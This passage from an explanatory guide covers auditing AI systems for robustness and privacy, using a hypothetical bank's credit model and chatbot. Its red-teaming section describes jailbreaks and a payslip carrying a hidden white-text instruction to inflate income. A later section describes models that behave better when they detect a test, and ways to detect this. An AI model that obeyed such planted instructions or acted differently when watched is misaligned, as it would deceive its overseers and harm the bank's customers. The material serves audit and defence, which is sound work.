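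The auditor can use past loans to estimate how fast such models go out of date. The bank trains a model on older loans only, and the auditor tests it on the most recent loans with known outcomes. Future changes may differ from past ones, though. After release, the bank can monitor whether incoming applications still resemble the training data. If they no longer do, somebody has to investigate whether accuracy has fallen, because a change in the data doesn't prove that it has.

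Owotogbe and colleagues want a fresh assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining or the discovery of a new attack. One of their respondents warned against repeating the audit after every minor change. The bank could list in advance which changes count as important.

### Searching for the worst case

Random errors are rarely the most harmful ones. An attacker can usually alter a correctly classified image so slightly that people see no difference, but the model misclassifies it (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

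The auditor first needs a threat model, a set of assumptions about what attackers know and can change. Applicants at the bank report their own income, debt, rent, savings and time in their current job. They can't change their record of missed payments, which comes from a credit agency. The auditor assumes here that the bank wouldn't notice an error of up to 10% in any of the five self-reported figures.

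Trying every combination would take too long. With 21 values for each figure there are about 4.1 million combinations per applicant, or 41 billion for the whole test set. So the auditor searches more selectively:

1. Take an applicant whom the model judges correctly.
2. Change each of the five figures slightly, in both directions, and note which change moves the score furthest towards the wrong decision.
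3. Keep that change and repeat, within the 10% limits.
4. Stop when the decision flips or no permitted change helps any more.
5. Start again from several random points, because the search can get stuck.

The model gives a score of 57 to one applicant who would not repay a loan, and correctly refuses the application. Overstating the applicant's income by 8% adds two points and understating their debt by 10% adds two more, which raises the score to 61, and the model approves. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's gradients to find such combinations faster.

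The search flips 2,300 of the 8,500 correct decisions. That leaves 6,200 correct out of 10,000, or 62%, far below the criterion of 80%. Anybody can confirm a flip by rerunning the altered application. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because a better one might have succeeded. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had seemed to work. The 62% is therefore an upper limit for this test set.

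The three results bear on five possible claims as follows:

| Claim about version 3.2 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 84% correct on usual applications | 85%, give or take 0.7 points | Supported |
| At least 80% correct with random income errors of up to 10% | 81%, give or take 0.8 points | Supported |
| At least 80% correct whatever errors of up to 10% the five figures contain | At most 62% | Refuted |
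| At least 60% correct under the same conditions | At most 62% | Undecided |
| At least 80% correct in a recession | None | Untested |

The auditor reaches the fourth verdict even though 62 is more than 60, because a more thorough search might bring the figure down to 55%.

The worst case also overstates the real risk, because some of the 2,300 flips are refusals of people who would repay, and they have no reason to misstate their figures to be refused. If the bank is worried about fraud, the auditor should report separately how many people who would not repay can get approved by misstating their figures.

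### Mathematical guarantees

Certification replaces the search with a proof that no permitted change can alter the decision. For a simple scorecard this takes one line. Suppose a model adds up two inputs, rescaled to comparable units, with weights of 3 and 4 points per unit, and an applicant is 10 points above the threshold. The smallest change that leads to a refusal has the size

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = 2.$$

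Size means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. No combination of changes with a size below 2 can turn this applicant's loan approval into a denial.

Neural networks have no such formula. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods of certifying them had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their answers. The smoothed model adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and an answer that had a clear majority remains the most frequent.

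Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how far the input can move. The smoothed model's answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$R$ is the certified radius, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, which is equally strong for every input. $p_A$ is the probability that the original model gives the most frequent answer, A, for a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up, B. $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution, converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$, and by symmetry $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx -1.28$.

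With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach this radius by changing one pixel by 64% of its range, or a thousand pixels by about 2% each.

The proof imagines the least favourable model that still gives answer A for 90% of the noisy copies. With two possible answers, this is a model that splits all inputs along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$, it gives answer A with probability

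$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers this probability from 90% to 75%, so A is still the majority answer. A change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, and beyond that A may no longer be the majority answer. Any other model with the same $p_A$ gives A at least as high a probability after the same change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

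In practice, the auditor must estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give answer A, the auditor can be 95% confident only that $p_A$ is at least about 0.88, which reduces the radius to roughly 0.6. Even with more samples, the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. The sampling also takes time, and according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), slow prediction and certification are the method's main weakness.

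Another cost is accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as stated:

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise ($\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
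| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These figures are from 2019, but they illustrate a trade-off built into the method. Adding more noise can increase the certified radius, but it also hides details the model needs.

A certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so it gives no guarantee if the bank runs the original model to save time. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but that answer may still be wrong. It also covers only changes that are small in L2 distance, which suits pixels better than loan applications. The bank can't add normally distributed noise to a postcode, and it would have to decide how many euros of income count as the same size of change as one missed payment. If a scorecard is good enough for the bank's purposes, the one-line calculation gives a better guarantee.

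### Machine-checked proofs of ordinary software

Other proofs cover the software around a model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods firm, in which the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, whereas a proof covers every input within its limits. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

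Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is too many for anyone to read, so a proof checker verifies each step. The guarantee applies only to 239 starting points for tests, to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Within these limits, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

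All of this concerns ordinary code, not AI models. A computer can check a proof that code has no memory errors because "no memory error" has an exact definition, which "approves the people who will repay" lacks. If the bank's software opens uploaded payslips with one of the 123 libraries, the proof is good evidence that a malformed file won't crash that step, but it has no bearing on the 62%. The bank also probably uses a different type of processor, which the guarantee doesn't strictly cover.

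### Red-teaming general-purpose models

The credit model has a few dozen inputs, and its threat model limits how much each can change. The language model behind the bank's chatbot accepts any text, so auditors have no radius to certify and can't list every change to test. They rely instead on human or automated red teams, which often look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

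A red-team claim has to describe the attackers as well as the system. The bank might claim that ten experienced testers who each have 40 hours and know the chatbot's full instructions can't get it to promise a loan on terms the bank doesn't offer. The testers should attack every route into the system. For example, one could upload a payslip containing an instruction to record a higher income, written in white text on a white background.

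Even a low success rate per attempt can leave a system vulnerable to repeated attacks. If one attempt in 100 works, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance ($1-0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once. Because attempts are so easy to repeat, the auditor should report how much effort the first success took and how many of the forbidden outcomes the team achieved. If 300 attempts all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. This applies only to attacks drawn from the same mixture, and the next attacker may try a different kind.

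Such results also go out of date as attackers improve. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in software, and that the standard defences against cyberattacks no longer suffice. Anthropic was describing ordinary software, but attackers can also use AI to write and refine prompts against a chatbot, so a red team that works only by hand probably no longer simulates them realistically.

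After the developer fixes the weaknesses, the team should test again with new variants of the successful attacks, because a filter may block little more than the exact prompts in the report. If the bank rents its language model from another company, that company can update it without telling anyone. The audit report therefore needs the date and version of the rented model, and it should list the parts the auditor couldn't examine.

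### Systems that notice a test

Every result so far assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions only while it ran. A provider could deliberately build similar behaviour into an AI system, but a language model might also learn it without anyone intending it, because test prompts often look artificial, with invented company names and overly convenient opportunities to misbehave.

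The auditor can use matched pairs to check whether the bank's chatbot behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. The auditor could take 1,000 conversations from the chatbot's logs and make a second version of each, with the same request but obvious signs of a test. If the chatbot breaks a rule in 30 of the realistic conversations and 8 of the artificial ones, the difference is 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should then report 3% as the better estimate of how often the chatbot breaks a rule in use, and treat earlier results from artificial tests with suspicion.

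Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The auditor can ask the model to sort the conversations into real and staged ones. If it does no better than chance, that is somewhat reassuring, though a model that conceals its behaviour could also conceal this ability. Researchers with access to the model's internals can search for a signal that separates tests from real use, suppress it and observe whether the behaviour changes.

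The most direct check is to draw a random sample of past conversations with customers and count the violations. These conversations weren't staged, so there was no test for the system to detect. The sample can't show how the system would respond to rare or dangerous requests that no customer has made yet, so the auditor still needs staged tests for those.

### Fallback drills

The safety part of this requirement covers what happens after the system fails. The bank might plan to return to an earlier version of the model or to pass doubtful cases to loan officers. An auditor can easily confirm that this control exists, but has to cause a failure to learn whether it works.

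In a drill, the auditor and a few managers choose a fault without telling the staff, such as a data feed that suddenly reports every income as zero. They set the criteria in advance: an alarm within 10 minutes, a switch to the previous version within 30, and no refusals based on the false data. Then they trigger the fault in a realistic copy of the system and time the response. Suppose the alarm sounds after 4 minutes and the switch happens after 25. Both times meet the criteria, but in those 25 minutes the model has refused 58 of 60 applications, and nobody has planned how to find and reverse those decisions. The bank fails the third criterion, and the drill has exposed a gap that the auditor might easily have missed by only reading the plan.

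The auditor should also test the fallback itself. An earlier version of the model may be less accurate or may not accept the current data format. The human agency and oversight requirement covers whether the loan officers can take over.

Passing doubtful cases to people can also distort the accuracy figures. Suppose the bank's model refers the 2,000 applicants closest to the threshold and decides the other 8,000 itself. If 780 of its 1,500 errors were among the 2,000, it now makes 720 errors in 8,000 decisions, and its accuracy rises from 85% to 91% even though the model hasn't improved. An auditor who sees an accuracy figure for such a system should ask what share of cases the figure leaves out, and how well people decide those.

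### What a robustness audit should cover

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to work out what an audit needs beyond such tests. They searched for academic studies from 2019 to February 2026, found 2,890 records and kept 74. From these they derived 43 "meta-requirements", general statements of what any method of auditing robustness should support. For example, an audit should define its scope, check the quality of its data and say who decides whether a system with an unsolved problem may stay in use.

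In the summer of 2026, 128 practitioners rated all 43 items. They agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. Two respondents pointed out that auditors often can't see into models, data and services from other companies. The team added a 44th item to cover this, but nobody has rated it.

The list is a useful reminder, particularly of the organisational points that technical testers tend to skip. The survey supports it less strongly than the 81.2% figure suggests. Few people would object to statements like "Should check data quality for robustness assessment", which 87.5% endorsed. Many respondents were also newcomers, with 57% aged 18 to 24 and 40% having less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. The team invited 1,720 people, and about 8% replied.

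The selection of studies is biased. The database search required terms such as "developer" and "interview" or "survey", so it probably missed much of the technical research on attacks and certification. The team acknowledges that this could exclude relevant work. The team has also not tried the list in real audits, so nobody knows yet whether auditors who follow it find more faults or reach sounder verdicts.

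One of the least popular items, with 73% agreement, concerned changing how a model is trained to make it more robust. The survey wording seemed to make this the auditors' job, and one respondent complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final wording, auditors assess whether such changes work. This is the right division of labour because an auditor who repairs a system will later have to judge their own repair.

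### What "appropriate" leaves open

None of the 44 items sets a threshold, and neither does the law. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and backup plans are one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data or components, adversarial examples, and attacks on confidentiality, which overlap with the privacy requirement.

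Providers have to declare the accuracy of their systems and the metrics they used, but Article 15 doesn't prescribe a level of accuracy or which metrics to use. It also doesn't specify how much noise a system must tolerate or how skilled an attacker it must resist. The Commission's only task here is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The bank could thus declare 85% accuracy, and it would still be debatable whether 62% under worst-case search is appropriate. The answer depends partly on the rest of the system. Few applicants can exploit the weakness if the bank checks all five figures against documents before it pays out a loan, but 62% is hard to defend if it pays out within minutes based on a web form.

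Standards will narrow this freedom without removing it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy thresholds or robustness measures for every high-risk system. The Centre's researchers expected standards to set rules for how providers choose and justify their metrics and thresholds. That is sensible, because a credit model and a medical scanner can fail in very different ways. But auditors will often have to judge a provider's justification instead of comparing a result with a prescribed threshold.

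Most of these standards are at an early stage. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on parts 4 (accuracy) and 5 (robustness) of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is further along and went to the members of CEN, the European standards committee, for comment in May 2026. *Article 15*, like Article 13, applies to the credit model from December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it applies from 2 August 2028.

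Until the standards are ready, an auditor can ask the bank to base its criterion on something outside the model. A criterion of 80% has such a basis if loan officers who work with the same noisy incomes decide 78% of cases correctly, but not if the bank chose it because it expected the model to score 81%.

### The comparison questions for robustness

Auditors have more ground truth for robustness than for explainability. For example, they can check a credit model's predictions against whether borrowers repay, which doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a good explanation. However, agreed thresholds are as scarce for robustness as they are for explainability.

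| | Accuracy, noise and shifted data | Worst-case search and red-teaming | Certification | Fallback drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Share of correct decisions under stated conditions | Share of decisions that survive the search, or effort needed for a successful attack | Size of the changes that cannot alter the answer | Time to detect and contain a failure, and harm in the meantime |
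| Ground truth | Yes, once outcomes are known | Yes for a successful attack; a failed attack proves little | A proof, under its assumptions | Yes, the auditor observes the response |
| Unit and threshold | Percentage, no agreed threshold | Several units, all dependent on the attacker's skill and effort | Radius, no agreed threshold | Minutes and number of people affected; the organisation sets the limits |
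| Access | Queries, outcomes and ideally the training data | Queries; internals make the search stronger | Queries for smoothing, weights for most other methods | A realistic copy of the system, and its staff |
| Ways to sway the result | Choosing mild noise or easy cases; leaving out referred cases | Limiting the attackers' time; repairing only known attacks; behaving differently in tests | Certifying a version that is not in use | Warning the staff; choosing an easy fault |

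## Privacy and data governance

An auditor of this requirement has to measure what a trained model leaks about the people in its training data and, separately, check how the organisation obtained, documented, corrected and deleted those data. A bank could train a model on records it had no right to use without the model leaking any of them, or it could obtain every record lawfully and still end up with a chatbot that outputs customers' account numbers.

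### Guessing who was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Sometimes that fact alone is sensitive. If the bank trained a model only on customers in debt counselling, anyone who could show that Ms Novak's record was in the data would learn that she had debt problems. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attack of this kind, tested on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the data sets consisted of hospital discharge records.

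Membership inference attacks work because models usually fit their training examples more closely than new ones. The simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how far the model's prediction is from the right answer, and flags everyone with a low loss as part of the training data. But an applicant with a high income and no debt is easy for any model to predict, so their loss will be low whether or not the bank trained on their record.

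Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for this with a likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA:

1. Train many imitations of the model, called shadow models, on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them include Ms Novak's record.
2. Calculate the loss on her record for each shadow model. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that included her record and another to the losses of those that didn't.
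3. Query the bank's real model with her record and calculate its loss.
4. Divide the height of the first curve at that loss by the height of the second. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, flag her as a member.

Suppose the losses average 0.30 with her record and 0.50 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.10. A loss of 0.32 from the real model would then be about five times as likely under the first curve as under the second.

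Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Carlini and colleagues argue that auditors should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, instead of average accuracy. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy.

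The problem also occurs in practice. On an image classifier, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most certain, only 48% were members of the training set. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

For the bank's credit model, the auditor takes 10,000 people whose records the bank used for training and 10,000 similar people whom it left out at random. The attack flags 300 of the first group and 100 of the second, so the TPR is 3% at an FPR of 1%. Average accuracy is only 51%, barely better than random guessing, but 75% of the flagged people are members. That percentage depends on half of the tested people being members. If only 1% were, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

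### From hit rates to a bound on privacy loss

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. Take two data sets, $D$ with Ms Novak's record and $D'$ without it, and any set $S$ of possible trained models. A training procedure $M$ has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair of data sets and every $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta,$$

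and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The probabilities come from random choices during training. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this with a training method called DP-SGD, which caps the influence of each record on every training step and adds random noise.

The audit bound follows in two steps. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attack flags Ms Novak. The probability on the left is then the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR, so

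$$\text{TPR}\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

With $\delta=0$, dividing by the FPR and taking logarithms gives

$$\varepsilon\geq\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Because the inequality holds for each person, it also holds for rates averaged over many people. For the bank's credit model, $\ln(0.03/0.01)\approx 1.1$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.1 before accounting for sampling error.

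Sampling error lowers the bound from the raw figure of 1.1. With 10,000 people in each group, the true TPR could be as low as 2.7% and the true FPR as high as 1.2%, which gives a bound of about 0.8. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, it would be about 0.1. If the bank had promised an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the larger audit would show that the promise was false. If it had promised an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the audit couldn't settle the question, even though the raw figure is higher than 1. The calculation also treats the guesses as independent, which isn't quite right because all the training records shaped the same model.

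A mathematical proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and an attack gives a lower limit. Auditors need the attack because errors in the analysis or the software can make the proven limit wrong, as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, at least one of them is wrong.

As with robustness, a failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If the TPR equals the FPR, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 1=0$, which holds for every training procedure, including those with no privacy protection. Attacks are also still improving. In September 2026, *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* reported an attack whose TPR at low FPRs was over 25% higher than that of strong earlier methods. If the bank passed a test with an older attack, the auditor should repeat the test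 with a newer one.

### Audits with planted records

Most ordinary customers' records hardly affect the model, so they are a weak test of whether it memorises its training data. Auditors can instead plant canaries, unusual records that the model is likely to memorise if it memorises anything. In the classic version of this test, the auditor trains the model many times with a canary and many times without it, then counts how often the canary is correctly detected and how often it is detected when it wasn't there. This repeated training may be practical for a small credit model but not for a large language model.

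Steinke and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single training run can be enough. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes the procedure, which would look like this at the bank:

1. Invent 1,000 applicants with odd combinations of values.
2. Toss a coin for each one to decide whether the record goes into the training data. Don't tell the attacker the results.
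3. Train the model once.
4. Let the attacker guess which canaries went in, and allow abstentions on doubtful ones.
5. Calculate the bound on $\varepsilon$ from the number of guesses and the number of correct ones.

With $\delta=0$, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. If the attacker gets 150 of 200 guesses right (75%), the estimated lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is $\ln(0.75/0.25)\approx 1.1$, or about 0.8 after allowing for sampling error. Steinke and colleagues proved that this calculation is valid even though all the canaries share one model.

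The canaries slightly distort the model, so the bank may prefer to plant them in a second copy. The audit then tests the training procedure rather than the exact model that makes decisions about customers. Carlini and colleagues say most audits rely on membership inference alone because planting canaries requires changing the training process.

One-run audits also tend to underestimate $\varepsilon$. With enough repetitions and the right pair of data sets, the classic audit gets arbitrarily close to the true value, but according to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, one-run audits don't seem to do so for some algorithms. Much recent work tries to narrow this gap. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises canaries to make them easier to detect. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using the attacker's scores without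 turning them into yes-or-no guesses.

The remaining gap is large when the promised $\varepsilon$ is small. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image classifiers trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 2, 4 or 10. Optimised canaries gave clearly higher bounds than random ones at 10, but at 1 every method gave a bound close to zero and the results varied widely between runs. An audit like this can expose a badly broken implementation, but it can't confirm that the bank has kept a promise of $\varepsilon=1$. To confirm that, the auditor has to check the proof and the code.

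For language models, the canaries are pieces of text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell and Andrew (2026) had a language model write them, using prompts tailored to the private data and a setting that makes the wording more random. The resulting texts fit the subject of the data but are unusual enough to stand out. Because they describe no real person, auditors can read them and plant them several times without endangering anyone's privacy.

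Mitchell and Andrew also tested for leaks through synthetic data. The bank might fine-tune (further train) an existing language model on customers' letters, then share artificial letters written by that model. An auditor can train another model on the artificial letters and look for traces of the original canaries in it. If the auditor finds any, replacing the real letters with artificial ones hasn't removed the private information.

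*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studied how canary design and training conditions affect the amount of memorisation an audit measures. The auditor should choose the canaries, because a bank that wants a good result could plant bland ones.

### Strong attacks on language models

For years, nobody knew whether membership inference did poorly on large language models because the models leaked little or because strong attacks took too much compute to run. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA, mostly using 128 shadow models.

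The main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With typical training, in which the model processes each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. The attack worked better when training data was repeated. The AUC was 0.620 for a model that processed its whole training set once, but 0.744 with half the data processed twice. For another model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

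AUC is an average, so it has the weakness Carlini and colleagues criticised. Hayes and colleagues report that more passes didn't always raise the true positive rate at very low false positive rates, and the models are small by today's standards. Still, the experiment suggests that the bank should look first at its fine-tuning data. A few thousand customer conversations used over several passes are probably at greater risk than web pages that the model's developer used once.

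### Extracting memorised text

Extraction is a more direct harm than membership inference because the attacker obtains the training data itself. In a common test, the auditor gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a training text and checks whether it reproduces the next 50. Measuring the probability of the correct continuation is better than checking a single output, since an attacker can try many times.

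Hayes and colleagues ran a version of this test on the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but they couldn't extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A determined attacker might make that many queries, but would also have to know the first half of the text and recognise the right continuation.

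So a successful membership attack doesn't show that the model will recite anyone's data. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) goes further and concludes that extraction audits are least reliable where membership audits are most reliable. One common shortcut measures how improbable a text is under the model. In one set of 240 planted texts, it put 140 on the safe side of a threshold, but a more exact search put those 140 on the unsafe side. An auditor of the bank's chatbot should run both membership and extraction tests and report the results separately.

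The same work measured how duplicates in the training data affect memorisation. Without differential privacy, the memorisation score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.007 for texts that occurred once, 0.035 for those that occurred twice, 0.178 for four times and 0.552 for eight. Removing duplicates is therefore a useful control, and an auditor with access to the training data can easily check whether the bank has done it.

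### Why membership inference is poor proof in court

Suppose Ms Novak writes a blog and suspects that a company has trained its language model on it. She runs a membership inference attack, and it flags her posts. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that this isn't sound evidence. She would have to show that the attack rarely flags texts the model wasn't trained on. To measure that rate, she would need versions of the model trained on the same data except her blog. She doesn't know what else is in the training data, and couldn't afford to retrain the model even if she did.

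Comparing her posts with ones she wrote after the model's training ended doesn't solve the problem. Newer posts have different topics and wording, so the attack may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones. Hayes and colleagues note that this flaw undermines several earlier studies that reported an AUC of about 0.8.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports another weakness that a company could exploit. The attacks often flag people who merely resemble a member. A company accused of using Ms Novak's loan record could show the court that the same attack flags several similar applicants whose records the company never had.

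Zhang and colleagues propose three sounder kinds of proof: random canaries, watermarks in the data, and extraction. To use a canary, Ms Novak could put a random 12-digit number in a post before the company collects it. She would later compare the probability the model assigns to her number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random numbers. Her number would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of ranking first if the model had not been trained on it.

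A bank's internal auditor has a list of the records in the training data and can hold out others at random, so they can measure both the false positive and false negative rates of a membership inference attack. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes this internal use, in which the model's owner attacks the model before release as part of a data protection impact assessment. Because the auditor already knows which records were used in training, the attack serves to measure leakage.

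### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the bank has an interest in claiming that its trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out a test in December 2024 after a request from the Irish authority. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

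- that somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- that somebody obtains such data from the model's answers, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that the bank or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can access. Under the opinion, good results against well-known attacks are evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

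Neither the opinion nor the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) gives a number for "insignificant", but the draft makes the idea more precise. It suggests comparing what someone can infer about a person from versions of the data or model made with and without that person's record. If the inference works equally well both ways, it comes from general patterns in the population. The comparison closely resembles the one in differential privacy. In the draft's example, a bank learns from past loans that people with certain attributes often default, and applies this to a new applicant. That inference doesn't count against the anonymity of the old loan data, because that data never included the applicant.

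The draft also states that an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large data set, but the attacker must be confident enough to treat that person differently. Guessing one employee's salary correctly doesn't count if the attacker can't tell which guess was right. This agrees with the case for low false positive rates. The imaginary attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty would be a serious problem for a claim of anonymity, unlike the one that is right 50.05% of the time. The bank's result, with 75% of flags correct in a balanced sample, falls in between, and an authority would have to judge it in context.

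The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ. The underlying law may also change. The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but the member states want to keep the present one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their October 2026 position would also amend the GDPR to say that developers may rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data for AI, as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament probably won't settle its position until February 2027. For now, auditors have to apply the existing rules.

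### Auditing how the bank handles data

The second audit starts with the legal basis, the ground on which the GDPR allows the bank to use personal data. Companies training a model often rely on legitimate interest. Under Opinion 28/2024, the interest must be lawful, precise and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The auditor asks for the written assessment of these conditions and checks that the bank made it before training began. If people have objected to the use of their data, the auditor can check what happened to a few of those objections.

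The bank has to make an appropriate check that the developer of the chatbot's rented language model didn't train it unlawfully. Much of the training data may come from websites. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend precise collection criteria, filters, the exclusion of sites that clearly oppose scraping, and timestamps. An auditor with access to the developer's collection software can test a filter by putting invented phone numbers on a web page and checking whether the filter removes them.

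Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. To check this, the auditor can have the bank retrain the credit model several times, leaving out a different input each time. If accuracy stays at 85% without marital status, the bank has little justification for keeping that input. A small loss of accuracy is harder to judge, so the bank should decide in advance how much an input must improve accuracy to justify its use.

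Lineage is the record of where data came from and what the organisation did to them. To check it, the auditor picks 50 training records at random and traces each back to its source, which can reveal data of unknown origin. The auditor then picks 50 source records and traces them forward, which can reveal losses, such as a conversion script that drops everyone with a foreign payslip. The bank should also store a digital fingerprint of the training file with each version of the model, so that the auditor can confirm which data belong to which version.

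To check deletion, the auditor does a similar search, taking 20 deletion requests that the bank has marked as complete and looking for those customers in databases, backups and training files. The model may still carry traces of them if the bank trained it before the deletion. With several hundred deleted customers, the auditor can compare the model's average loss on their records with that on records of similar people who were never in the data. A clearly lower loss for the deleted customers suggests that their records still influence the model. The bank may then have to retrain the model, depending partly on whether it counts as anonymous.

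Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also document the data's origin and preparation. The use of sensitive data to detect bias falls under the fairness requirement. Like Articles 13 and 15, Article 10 applies to the credit model from December 2027.

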